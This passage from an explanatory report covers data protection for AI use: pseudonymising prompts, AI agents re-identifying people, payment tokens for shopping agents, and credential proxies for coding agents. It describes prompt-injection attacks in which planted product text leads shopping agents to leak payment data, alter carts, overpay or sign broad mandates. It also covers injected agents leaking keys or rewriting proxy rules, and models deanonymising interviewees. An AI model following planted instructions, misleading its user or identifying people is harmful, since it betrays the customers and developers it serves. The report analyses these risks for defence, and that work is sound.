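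Beskorovainyi also built a tool on top of GLiNER Guard and pii-guard. Once it finds a name or number, it hides every other mention of it in the document. The tool leaked personal data in 0.2% of the UK documents and 0.3% of the Russian ones. He published the test files and rules before running this final test, so he could not adjust them to suit the result. But he developed the tool on six earlier sets of documents from the same generator, and he chose the unusual formats himself. He tested no real documents, which may contain mistakes that the generator does not produce and the tool is not built to handle.

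### Stand-ins that come back changed

Beskorovainyi then had two models that run on an ordinary computer, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, write summaries and reply letters from the protected documents. In 760 English answers, the models altered 65 of his tool's labels, and the tool restored all of them because it tolerates changes such as a missing bracket or extra space. His scoring program recorded one failure, but he checked it by hand and found that the tool had restored the name correctly.

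Other label formats were less reliable. Pii-guard uses longer tags that resemble web page code. If a model changed one, pii-guard's strict matching almost always failed to restore the value. When Beskorovainyi gave Qwen pii-guard's own instructions, Qwen dropped the tags altogether in more than half of its answers.

Restoring names in Russian was harder because their endings change with their role in the sentence. Beskorovainyi's tool restored about 95% of name labels correctly, short of his 99% target. In one case it turned the surname Kharitonov into the plural Kharitony. An earlier version of his scoring program accepted such plurals, which would have inflated the overall success rate for Russian to more than 99.8%.

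The models also invented labels. Qwen wrote 21 in its English answers and 85 in its Russian ones. In many of the saved examples, the model was replying to a Russian certificate and wrote `[ORG_2]` for an organisation that the document did not name. A program cannot restore a value that never existed, so it should at least warn the user that an unknown label remains.

Elmahallawy and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B repeated 42% of the stand-ins in its answers, Gemma-2-2B 49% and Phi-3.5-mini 80%. Their system restored every stand-in that a model repeated. Some omissions are expected, because an answer doesn't need to mention every detail in the question. In a separate test with the Llama model, 38.2% of the personal values came back to the user with protection and 38.4% without it, so the stand-ins seem to have caused almost none of the omissions. Neither of the 2026 studies tested the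 large commercial models that companies are most likely to want protection from, and those may copy stand-ins more faithfully.

### Identifying a person from the rest of the text

Even if the program replaces every name and number, the remaining text may identify the person who wrote it. Suppose Helen Marsh adds that she was staying at the hotel to collect a national beekeeping prize. A provider could search the web for the prizewinner to find out who `[NAME_1]` was.

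In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well AI models can identify the person a text is about. They generated 822 interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person, and removed the direct identifiers. The five most successful setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Some models could identify people without searching the web, using what they had learned in training, and three of them identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees this way.

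Wen and Li then took a sample of interviews whose subjects the models could identify and hid the names of all people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of these interviews. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

These figures overstate the risk to a typical hotel guest. Wen and Li chose people who were unusually easy to find because they had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released in anonymised form, the researchers verified matches for only 43, or 3.4%. They had no list of the true identities, so they could not count the people they missed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) estimates that AI agents correctly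 identified at least 9 of 125 interview participants.

A model may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a set of records without names, a second source with overlapping clues and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers built each pair of sources with exactly one match, which made the task easier than searching the whole web.

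Researchers also used AI agents to repeat a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. The agents had to find one customer among 1,000 from a few inexact ratings and dates. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the specialised method designed for the original attack. An attacker can now describe the task in ordinary language instead of writing such a method.

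A hotel can reduce this risk by removing more details from the email, such as the beekeeping prize. But the model may need those details to write a good reply, and no detector can identify in advance which harmless-looking combination of facts points to one person.

### When pseudonymised text is personal data for the recipient

Under PCI DSS, a token can be in scope on one server and out of scope on another. EU law now treats pseudonymised data in a similar way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, explains in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* that pseudonymisation weakens the link to a person without aiming to cut it completely, and that truly anonymous data falls outside the law.

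The leading case is EDPS v SRB, which the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) decided on 4 September 2025. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) recounts that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, was considering compensation for former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. During that process, the SRB sent pseudonymised data to a third party. The court had to decide whether the data was still personal.

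According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, whether pseudonymised data counts as personal data depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way, so the ruling matters to private companies too.

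The board followed this approach in draft guidelines on anonymisation, adopted on 7 July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The draft is open for comment until 30 October 2026, so the wording may change (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*). Separate guidelines on pseudonymisation were still a consultation draft in February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation*).

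Helen Marsh's email is still personal data for the hotel after the program replaces her name, because the hotel keeps the list linking `[NAME_1]` to her. The model's provider does not have that list, so if the rest of the email contains only a complaint about a discount, the hotel can argue that the provider has no reasonable way to identify her. That argument fails if the detector misses her signature, and it is weak if she mentions the beekeeping prize.

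Under PCI DSS, the test is whether someone who controls a system could get at card data. The court's test is harder to apply to a prompt, because the provider may be able to identify the guest without recovering the hotel's list. What counts as reasonable may also change as web-searching agents make identification easier, so text that was once anonymous to a provider may not remain so.

De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’* points out that the organisation that collected the data must meet its original obligation to inform people even if the data is not personal for the recipient. The hotel therefore cannot leave the model's provider out of its privacy notice just because it sends labels instead of names.

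## Card tokens issued to shopping agents

An agent that books a hotel room has to pay for it. Payment companies keep the PAN out of the agent's context window by giving it a high-value token, which can be used to pay, but only within set limits. The limits on a phone wallet's token mostly concern the device, but an agent may also choose what to buy, so its limits have to reflect what the customer asked for.

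### Four schemes at different stages

Mastercard's Agent Pay uses Agentic Tokens, which build on the network tokens that Mastercard already issues for contactless payments and stored cards. According to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, only verified agents can start a payment. The merchant also receives data about what the customer wanted, including the cart's contents, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, an openly published companion specification, provides a record of what the customer authorised.

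Agent Pay is live, but few people use it. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports from Mastercard's third-quarter 2026 earnings call that Shopify's Shop Pay uses Agent Pay on several AI platforms. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said the market was in its "early days" and volumes were not yet significant.

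Visa Intelligent Commerce is Visa's programme for agent payments. Its most public part, the Trusted Agent Protocol, helps merchants distinguish Visa-approved agents from other bots. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* offers the specification to merchants and developers. The initial version applies only to the Visa network, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (September 2026) described both networks as still developing ways for agents to buy things, while many shoppers remained wary of giving agents the final say.

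OpenAI and Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). In OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the customer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's processor or vault, which returns a single-use token. Stripe's version is the shared payment token. Adyen and Checkout.com (in *Agentic Commerce Protocol*) document the same kind of request, so merchants do not have to use Stripe. The processors' documentation does not show how many customers pay this way.

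Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It was the least established of the four when Aviv, Gandh and colleagues tested it for *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). They found no complete public deployment and had to build their own. Google's AI Mode and Gemini use a different protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), for ordinary checkouts. Merchants can add AP2 for purchases an agent makes while the customer is absent, but it only takes effect if both the merchant and the platform declare support, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

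### One booking through AP2

Suppose the guest wants a room for Friday but thinks the hotel's prices are too high. Before going to bed, the guest tells an agent to book a room if it finds one for $180 or less. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the booking might work like this:

1. The agent drafts two permissions, called open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay. They allow a payment of up to $180, only to this hotel and only until Friday noon.
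2. A trusted screen, which must not depend on a language model, shows the guest these limits and obtains a signature. The mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. During the night, the agent finds a room for $172. The hotel signs the details of the booking and sends them to the agent.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for that exact booking and signs them with its private key. Each contains a hash of the hotel's signed details, so neither works for a different booking.
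5. The credential provider, which supplies the guest's payment details, checks the payment mandate against the guest's limits. If everything matches, it gives the agent a payment credential for this booking.
6. The agent sends the hotel the credential and the mandate for the purchase. The hotel checks the signatures, the hash and the guest's limits on what the agent may buy.
7. The hotel's processor confirms that the credential belongs to this booking and requests the payment. The issuer approves or declines it.

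Aviv and colleagues note that AP2 does not change how the issuer decides. If the guest stays to finish the booking, the trusted screen shows the exact room and price, and the guest approves those instead of a set of limits.

The agent's signature shows the hotel that the guest authorised this agent. Visa's protocol checks whether Visa has approved the agent. The agent signs its web request, and the hotel or the company that delivers the hotel's website compares the signature with Visa's registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Neither check shows whether the agent has chosen the right room.

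ACP puts the limits in the request for a token. For the $172 room, the relevant part, in the format of Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, might be:

```json
"allowance": {
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 17200,
  "currency": "usd",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_123",
  "merchant_id": "hotel_example",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-09T12:00:00Z"
}
```

The token's allowance gives the amount in cents. According to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol explained*, a company guide, the processor refuses to release the card details outside the allowance's limits. The token works for one checkout at one merchant, so a thief who copies it from the agent's context cannot spend it elsewhere. The allowance has no field for the kind of room a hotel guest wanted.

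| Scheme | What it binds | Who enforces this | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The token to a verified agent, with controls on each transaction | Mastercard, with the issuer deciding on the payment | Live, with low volumes |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The request to an agent in Visa's registry | The merchant or the company that delivers its website | Specification open to merchants and developers |
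| ACP | The token to an amount, currency, merchant, checkout and expiry time | The merchant's processor or vault | Available from several processors |
| AP2 | The payment to a signed checkout and, if the customer is absent, to an agent's key and the customer's limits | The credential provider, the merchant and its processor | Specification and partial sample code |

Some processors give agents one-time virtual card numbers instead. Mastercard regards these as a stopgap and does not support them, according to The Paypers. A single-use number also limits the damage from a leak. Mastercard has a commercial reason to prefer its own tokens, since it sees an opportunity to charge for new uses by agents.

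### Shop pages that mislead the agent

Most published tests concern AP2. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (January 2026) built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials. In another test, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten trials. The study used one shopping request and measured rankings, not completed purchases.

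A larger study, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested Google's unmodified AP2 sample code. The researchers planted three kinds of text in product descriptions:

| Planted text | What the agent did | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods | Retrieved them | 90% of 50 trials |
| An instruction to change the cart | Added an item or changed a price or total | 56% of 50 trials |
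| A false claim about stock, for example that a costlier product had replaced the cheaper one | Recommended the costlier product | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The researchers reworded the instructions over three rounds, so these rates reflect a persistent attacker. Initially, the first attack succeeded 32% of the time and the second 14%. The third result comes from a newer model than the other two, and on the older model the false claim worked only 23.3% of the time.

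The false claim is the hardest to block because it contains no command for a filter to recognise. It worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. It worked 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested another product. A model can therefore resist this attack, but a payment protocol cannot control which model a customer's agent uses.

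Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. The assistant only made recommendations in this test and did not pay for anything.

### What spending limits stop

AP2's security document, quoted by Louck and colleagues, calls it "infeasible" to prevent prompt injection, in which planted text misleads an agent, and relies on the customer's limits to contain the damage. However, the sample agent for customers who are present sets no limits, and Google's software accepts an empty list of limits without an error. The sample agent for absent customers does set limits.

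To see what such limits would stop, the researchers ran AP2's own checks on the results of attacks against 27 models. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect the money. A ceiling equal to the requested price blocked all 534 inflated prices, but it let through all 597 unwanted extras because they left the total unchanged. A tight ceiling also blocked all 567 cases in which the agent had switched to a costlier product, but a generous budget would have let them through.

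So an agent misled by a web page can still make a purchase within its limits. Suppose the hotel also had a $140 room that suited the guest, but its listing falsely said the $172 room had replaced it. The agent would book the $172 room, and every check in the seven steps would pass. The guest would overpay by $32, but the limits would still prevent anyone from using the permission to charge $2,000 or pay another merchant.

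Louck and colleagues built additional checks that compare the cart with the products the agent saw. These checks blocked altered carts without rejecting legitimate ones. However, they accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, because those carts matched the listing.

The proposed remedy is to ask the customer before buying anything that costs more than the cheapest suitable product. This rule flagged all 68 purchases. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of costlier products. In all 16, the customer had not stated a budget.

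Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes these interruptions without weakening the protection. This seems too optimistic, because under their rule an agent with a budget needs no further confirmation. With the guest's $180 limit, the agent could book the $172 room without asking. A lower limit would help, but a guest who wants an agent to watch prices overnight may not know how low to set it. Asking the guest to approve each purchase is also less effective if the screen shows only the $172 room and not the cheaper one.

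### Attacks on the limits and the identity checks

A misled agent can also request overly broad limits. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a customer wanted a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's page claimed the purchase might need authorization for up to $80, and its price tool left out the payee's name. The agent drafted a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who could receive the money. The customer saw these terms described as "checkout headroom" and signed. The merchant then charged $80 for the camera, and every signature was valid.

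The attack also depended on the agent's rule for questioning such changes, which had become too lenient after an update. Aviv and colleagues propose that ordinary software outside the model compare the mandate with the customer's stated limit. The trusted screen should also show the exact maximum and warn when the mandate does not restrict the payee.

In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a thief with a stolen card runs a shopping agent and has it attach a low risk score and a false statement that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. In their test system, the credential provider then released the payment credential and the processor skipped the real check. They recommend accepting risk data only if an authorised source has signed it. They did not test whether card networks or issuers would catch the fraud.

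Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for flaws in the protocols' rules instead of trying to deceive a model. They modelled AP2, ACP and two other payment protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that break a security rule. Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 known or test problems and found 40 new ones, such as steps that are individually valid but together lead to an unauthorised result. They confirmed ten of the findings with working attacks or other checks on the protocols' code and message formats. The totals combine all four protocols, so they do not show how secure ACP or AP2 is by itself.

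### The designers' response

Louck and colleagues told Google about the attack on other customers' payment methods. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the fix depends on another change, and the attack still worked on the current sample code when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper. Google was also still reviewing their separate report on false product claims. Jiang and colleagues also informed the protocols' developers, who were still investigating or fixing several of the problems.

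Fixing the first bug would not help the guest who paid $172 instead of $140. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but here they would show that the guest authorised up to $180 and that the hotel charged the price it had signed. AP2 does not require these records to include the listing that misled the agent, so the guest would need other evidence of the false claim.

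## Credential proxies for AI agents, tested against the payment rules

The card networks can give a shopping agent its own token because they also process the payment. GitHub accepts only keys it has issued, so a substitute from another company would not work. To use a GitHub key without seeing it, an agent needs a credential proxy, which adds the real key to the agent's outgoing request or swaps it in for a placeholder, much as VGS replaces an alias with a card number.

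### Three designs

Fly.io, a hosting company, built Tokenizer in 2023 to protect its web application, which it trusted less than any other part of its systems. *Tokenized Tokens* (Toews, 2023) explains how the company stopped adding other companies' API keys to that application. Fly.io encrypts each new API key with Tokenizer's public key, and only Tokenizer holds the private key that decrypts it. The application stores the encrypted API key and sends it to Tokenizer with each request. Tokenizer decrypts the API key, puts it into the request and forwards the result.

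Tokenizer keeps no record of the API keys it handles, so it resembles vaultless tokenization. The encrypted package can also carry restrictions, including a password that the client must present and a list of hosts that may receive the key (project documentation on pkg.go.dev, 2023).

Infisical sells a secret store, where companies keep passwords and API keys. Its credential proxy, described in *Agent Proxy*, leaves the real keys in that store. An administrator defines a "proxied service", a rule such as one that adds the company's Stripe key to every request for `api.stripe.com`. The agent and the proxy have separate identities at Infisical, and only the proxy's identity can read the key. When an agent sends its first request, the proxy looks up which services that agent may use, fetches their keys from Infisical and holds them in memory. It checks again every 60 seconds by default, so an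 agent loses access about a minute after an administrator withdraws it.

Infisical has since deprecated Agent Proxy. Existing services still work, but new ones must use Agent Vault, which shares its name with the open-source product that Agent Proxy was meant to replace. Like Agent Proxy, the new Agent Vault attaches keys to outgoing requests. According to Infisical, it groups the services an agent may use into an "access bundle" and grants the bundle for a session, which can last 30 minutes, a week or indefinitely.

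The third design, fnox, runs on the developer's computer. fnox's *Credential proxy* describes a command that starts an agent with placeholders and runs a small proxy beside it. The real keys can stay in a password manager until fnox fetches them.

Only Fly.io links its proxy to payment tokenization. Toews calls Tokenizer's approach "pretty similar to how payment processors tokenize payment card information, hence the name". fnox's description of its proxy and Infisical's launch posts don't mention payment tokenization. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* instead compares its design with systems from Anthropic, Vercel and Cloudflare that also keep keys away from agents.

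Tokenizer was not designed for agents, but some Fly.io customers later wanted to use it with them. In the forum thread *Sprites + Tokenizer*, one customer described running the coding agent Claude Code in a Sprite, Fly.io's version of a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). The customer found that the Sprite seemed cut off from the private network where Tokenizer would normally run.

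### One request through fnox

Suppose a developer at the hotel asks a coding agent to report a bug in the booking system on GitHub. The developer has written this rule, adapted from fnox's example:

```toml
[[proxy.rules]]
domain = "api.github.com"
paths = ["/repos/hotel-example/**"]
methods = ["GET", "POST"]
header = "authorization"
secret = "GITHUB_TOKEN"
```

1. The developer starts the agent with `fnox proxy run -- claude`. fnox fetches the real key from the password manager and generates a random placeholder.
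2. fnox starts its proxy and then the agent. The agent finds the placeholder in `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the environment variable where it would normally find the key. Other variables tell the agent's software to send web requests through the proxy and to trust the proxy's temporary certificate.
3. The agent sends the bug report to `https://api.github.com/repos/hotel-example/booking/issues`, with the placeholder in the authorization header.
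4. The proxy checks GitHub's certificate and compares the domain, method, path and header with the rule. Everything matches, so it replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. GitHub accepts the key and files the report. If GitHub's reply contained the key, fnox would put the placeholder back before the agent saw it.

With invented values, the header changes like this:

```text
From the agent:  Authorization: Bearer p7KxR2mVq9LdT4wZc8Hn
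To GitHub:       Authorization: Bearer ghp_Yb3eUo6sFj1kXa5tGi0r
```

If a prompt-injected agent tries to send its key to another website, fnox refuses the request because that site has no rule. If the agent tries to delete the repository, fnox doesn't insert the key because the `DELETE` method isn't on the list.

Tokenizer would receive the encrypted key in a separate `Proxy-Tokenizer` header. The client has to reach Tokenizer over unencrypted HTTP, so that connection needs its own protection, such as a private network. Infisical's proxy can work without a placeholder, because it can write the authorization header itself for any request to the right host.

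### The 2011 conditions and the agent's sandbox

The PCI Council sets the conditions under which a system that handles only tokens can leave the scope of PCI DSS. The table applies these conditions to an agent that runs in a sandbox and reaches the internet only through the proxy. The real key takes the place of the card number, and the proxy and its secret store take the place of the tokenization system.

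| Condition from 2011, in short | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can compute the secret from tokens | Pass | A random placeholder has no mathematical relation to the key. Tokenizer's package is useless without the private key. |
| An attacker who takes over the system cannot retrieve the secret | Depends | The attacker gets the key if a permitted service echoes it and the proxy doesn't remove it, or if the secret store is within reach. |
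| Barriers separate the system from anything that can detokenize or reach the tokenization system | Fail | The agent can trigger a swap with every request. |
| The system has no connection to the tokenization system | Fail | The agent's requests go through the proxy. |
| The system is outside the protected environment and holds no credentials for it | Fail | The sandbox is connected to the proxy and, with Tokenizer or Infisical, holds a password or token that the proxy accepts. |
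| No sensitive data arrives through another channel | Depends | A user may paste a key into the chat, and some keys cannot go through the proxy. |
| No sensitive data remains from before | Depends | A new sandbox is clean, but a copied project folder may contain old keys. |

One could object to the third result because part of that condition concerns programs that can submit a token and retrieve the real value, and an agent behind a good proxy never retrieves the key. But the condition also requires isolation from anything with access to the tokenization system, and the agent needs that access to do its work. The online shop's refund service was a less certain case because it could only order a refund, whereas an agent writes the whole request, including the address and the message, and the proxy adds a valid key to it.

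Better settings would not fix the three failures, because an agent could meet those conditions only if it never used the key. The analytics system can meet them because it counts returning customers without charging them.

The current standard's test is more useful for comparing proxies because it is based on what an intruder in full control of the system could do to the protected data. If the proxy runs on another machine, sends the GitHub key only to GitHub and removes it from replies, an intruder in the sandbox could use the key but should not be able to read it, so the sandbox could pass. The sandbox fails if the proxy sends the key to any destination the agent specifies.

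An agent that runs directly on a developer's laptop also fails. fnox warns that its proxy is not a sandbox, and that any program running under the developer's account can read fnox's configuration or run `fnox get` to obtain the keys. For untrusted agents, fnox recommends a container or virtual machine that blocks access to the secret store and direct access to the internet. Without that isolation, fnox still prevents some accidents, such as an agent printing its environment variables into its context window, but it does not stop a prompt injection that tells the agent to look for the key.

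A program can also ignore the variables that direct its traffic to the proxy, and could then send source code or customer data to any website without the proxy checking or recording the request. This doesn't expose the GitHub key, because GitHub would receive only a placeholder and reject it.

### The placeholder as a high-value token

A placeholder works like what the PCI Council calls a high-value token. A thief who can use the agent's placeholder through the proxy can act on GitHub in the hotel's name without learning the real key. Credential proxies have several controls to limit such misuse, and some resemble the domain restrictions on network tokens.

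One control limits where a placeholder works. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a proxy for the company's Hermes agent that accepts no connections from outside the host machine, so a thief who copies a placeholder to another computer cannot use it there. On Linux, other containers on the same machine may be able to reach the proxy, so a compromised container with a copy of the placeholder could use the real key at the permitted services.

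Tokenizer's password serves a similar purpose, because the encrypted package can't be used without it. But the agent's software needs both the package and the password for every request, so an intruder in the sandbox gets both. The hotel's booking server has the same weakness when it holds both its aliases and its VGS password.

A short lifetime also helps, because a thief has less time to use an Agent Vault session that expires after 30 minutes than one that lasts a week. Infisical also lets an administrator revoke a session, which takes effect within 60 seconds by default. Permit.io's *Security* says that company's own proxy limits one agent to 600 requests per minute to one host by default. At that rate, an agent could send 600 requests in the 60 seconds that Infisical's revocation can take. Permit.io's proxy allows requests without counting them if it cannot reach its request counter,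 and the company tells customers not to treat the limit as a security boundary.

Permit.io also offers an optional check for hijacked agents. At the start of each session, the agent describes its task in exactly twelve words, with no repeats. If the description differs sharply from earlier ones, the proxy blocks the agent until a person approves it again. This may catch an agent that accurately describes its new, malicious task, but an attacker who knew about the check could tell the agent to repeat an earlier description.

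These controls limit who can use the placeholder, where and for how long, but none of them can detect a permitted request that the developer didn't want.

### Random placeholders that people can recognise

The problems with FF3 arose because card tokens often have to fit into a few digits. API keys and the fields that carry them are usually long, so placeholders can be much longer than card tokens. A random string of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10^35 possible values, compared with a million for six digits, which makes guessing impractical. The proxy looks up the placeholder in a list, so there is no cipher to break.

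Tokenizer encrypts the real API key, but it doesn't need format-preserving encryption because the result can be longer than the original. It shares the main weakness of vaultless systems, because a thief with its private key could read every encrypted package copied so far. Fly.io would then have to cancel each API key with the company that issued it.

Format still matters to software that checks a key before sending it. A library might reject any GitHub key that doesn't begin with `ghp_`, so fnox and Infisical let the developer choose a placeholder that does. The placeholder then looks like a real key, just as a 16-digit card token looks like a PAN. A scanner that searches code for leaked GitHub keys may mistake the placeholder for a real one, and after enough false alarms, staff may dismiss a real leak.

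Hermes avoids this by starting its placeholders with text such as `hermes-proxy-openrouter-`, which a scanner or a person reading a log can recognise. Where a library insists on `ghp_`, the developer could use `ghp_PLACEHOLDER` followed by random characters, provided the library accepts the length. Reserving a range of leading digits for card tokens solves the same problem. If a recognisable placeholder appears in a public bug report, the hotel also learns that its agent is copying credentials into text, without losing a real key.

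The random part matters because some proxies find the placeholder by looking for exact matches. Infisical replaces every match in the parts of the request that the administrator selects, which can include the body. Suppose the administrator picks the placeholder `github-key` and selects the body. If the agent then posted a bug report to GitHub containing "the github-key setting is missing", the proxy would insert the real key and GitHub would show it to everyone who can read the report.

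A random placeholder prevents that accident but not an attack. A prompt injection could tell the agent to include its placeholder in the bug report, and the proxy would again replace it with the real key. A list of permitted hosts would not help, because the request would be going to a permitted host. The safest choice is to replace the placeholder only in the header where GitHub expects the key. fnox makes this simpler by never replacing anything in the body.

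### Who can change the rules

A credential proxy, like a payment company's vault, is only as safe as the permissions around it. Infisical separates permission to use a service from permission to read its key, as Basis Theory does with `token:use` and `token:read`. But the rule that connects the key to a host is just as sensitive. According to Infisical, anyone with the "Edit" permission can change a service's host pattern. They could replace `api.github.com` with the address of their own server and have an agent send a request there, and the proxy would deliver the real key. Unless Infisical also checks that the editor may read that key, they would obtain a secret they had no permission to see.

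fnox keeps its rules in a configuration file. If the agent can write to that file, an attacker could use a prompt injection to tell it to add a rule for the attacker's server. The rule might take effect the next time the developer starts the agent, and nothing on the screen would look unusual. The developer should keep the file outside the folders that the agent can change. The command `fnox proxy rules` lists the current rules without fetching any keys, so the developer can check them before starting the agent.

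Tokenizer instead keeps its list of permitted hosts inside the encrypted package, where the client cannot edit it. Making a package with a different list requires the real API key, so changing the rules gives nobody access to a new secret. This is an advantage over the other two designs, but Fly.io has to encrypt the key again whenever a host changes. The list is also optional, and a package without one can go to any server the client chooses, including one run by a thief.

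The proxy also needs protection. Infisical's built-in role for the proxy could read every secret in a project, so an intruder who took over the proxy could do the same. Infisical recommends a narrower role in production. Permit.io doesn't let anyone read stored secrets back through its interface, but by default it writes them to disk unencrypted. Even if customers turn encryption on, an intruder who controls the running program could get the secrets, as at CircleCI.

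An attacker who can change the proxy address that agents use can do damage without changing the rules. Many teams keep their Infisical settings in a file in the project's repository. Infisical does not read the proxy's address from that file, because an attacker who edited it could then redirect every agent's traffic to their own machine. That machine would not have the real keys, but it could collect the agents' Infisical tokens and anything else they sent.

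The payment industry's separation of duties also works well for the hotel. The person who directs the agent should not be able to edit its rules alone, and a second person should approve any new host. An administrator who can edit the rules but cannot read the keys can often still get them with one extra step.

### Keys that leak before the proxy sees them

British Airways lost card numbers in the customer's browser, where a vault could not protect them. A credential proxy likewise can't protect a key that is exposed before it is stored. If a developer pastes a GitHub key into the chat and asks the agent to save it in Infisical, the key has already entered the context window and probably the model provider's logs. Moving it to Infisical afterwards doesn't remove those copies. The developer has to create a new key at GitHub and enter it directly into Infisical.

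Files are a less obvious capture point. Developers often keep keys in a settings file in the project folder, which a coding agent may read while looking for something else. Infisical says keys also end up in shell history, log files and error reports. Before introducing a proxy, the hotel should search for old keys and replace any that the agent could have seen. This is equivalent to the council's rule about card data left over from before tokenization.

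A proxy's own setup can also put real keys in the sandbox. Infisical's command for starting an agent deliberately gives the agent the real value of any secret its identity can read, because the agent may need some values in its own code. But an administrator who grants read access to a whole folder could give the agent the keys that the proxy is supposed to hide. In that case, the command won't start the agent unless the administrator overrides it.

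Other keys stay in the sandbox because the proxy cannot swap them. Amazon Web Services requires a signature computed from each request with a secret key, so the request contains no secret key to replace. Nous Research warns that Hermes keeps real Amazon credentials in its sandbox if the developer has set them, along with some Google credentials. This limit applies only to proxies that simply replace keys. Tokenizer can compute a basic signature itself for services that need one, so the signing key never has to reach the client.

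Fly.io has the best answer to the capture problem, at least for services that use OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". After the user approves the login, Google gives the application an access token. Fly.io's web application would normally receive that token in readable form, and an intruder could copy it before the application encrypted it. Fly.io therefore built a second program, SSOkenizer, which handles the exchange with Google, encrypts the access token for Tokenizer and passes only the encrypted version to the application.

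SSOkenizer protects an access token in roughly the way hosted fields protect a card number, by sending the secret straight to the guarded system. An agent could use the same method by sending the developer to a GitHub approval page and receiving only a placeholder afterwards. However, hosted fields did not stop skimmers from displaying fake card forms, and an agent under an attacker's control could also claim that the connection had failed and ask the developer to paste a key into the chat. The proxy cannot prevent this, so the developer needs to know that the agent never has a good reason to ask for a key.

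## Where agent credentials differ from card numbers

A credential proxy can hide a GitHub key from an agent about as well as a vault hides card numbers from a booking system, but hiding the key achieves less. A key usually permits more than a card number does, and an agent is easier to mislead than a booking system. Few APIs have anyone who can decline or reverse a bad request, and most keys don't show who is using them.

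### What one stolen stand-in can do

Suppose a thief takes over the hotel's booking system and misuses the network token for one guest's card. Another takes over the hotel's coding agent and can use its placeholder for a GitHub key with broad access. Neither thief learns the real card number or key.

| | Network token for one guest's card | Placeholder for a broad GitHub key |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can do | Charge that guest's account at the hotel | Read private code, change it, delete it and add further keys |
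| Who can refuse | The token service provider and the issuer | The proxy, if its rules are narrow, and GitHub, if the key's permissions are |
| Who can be harmed | One cardholder, or whoever bears the loss | The hotel and possibly all its guests |
| What can be undone | The charge | Deletions and changes, if the hotel has a backup, but not disclosure |

The ability to change code may be the most dangerous. If the hotel publishes new code without a second person's review, the thief can use one GitHub placeholder to add a script to the booking page that copies the card details of every guest who books. The British Airways attacker used a similar script.

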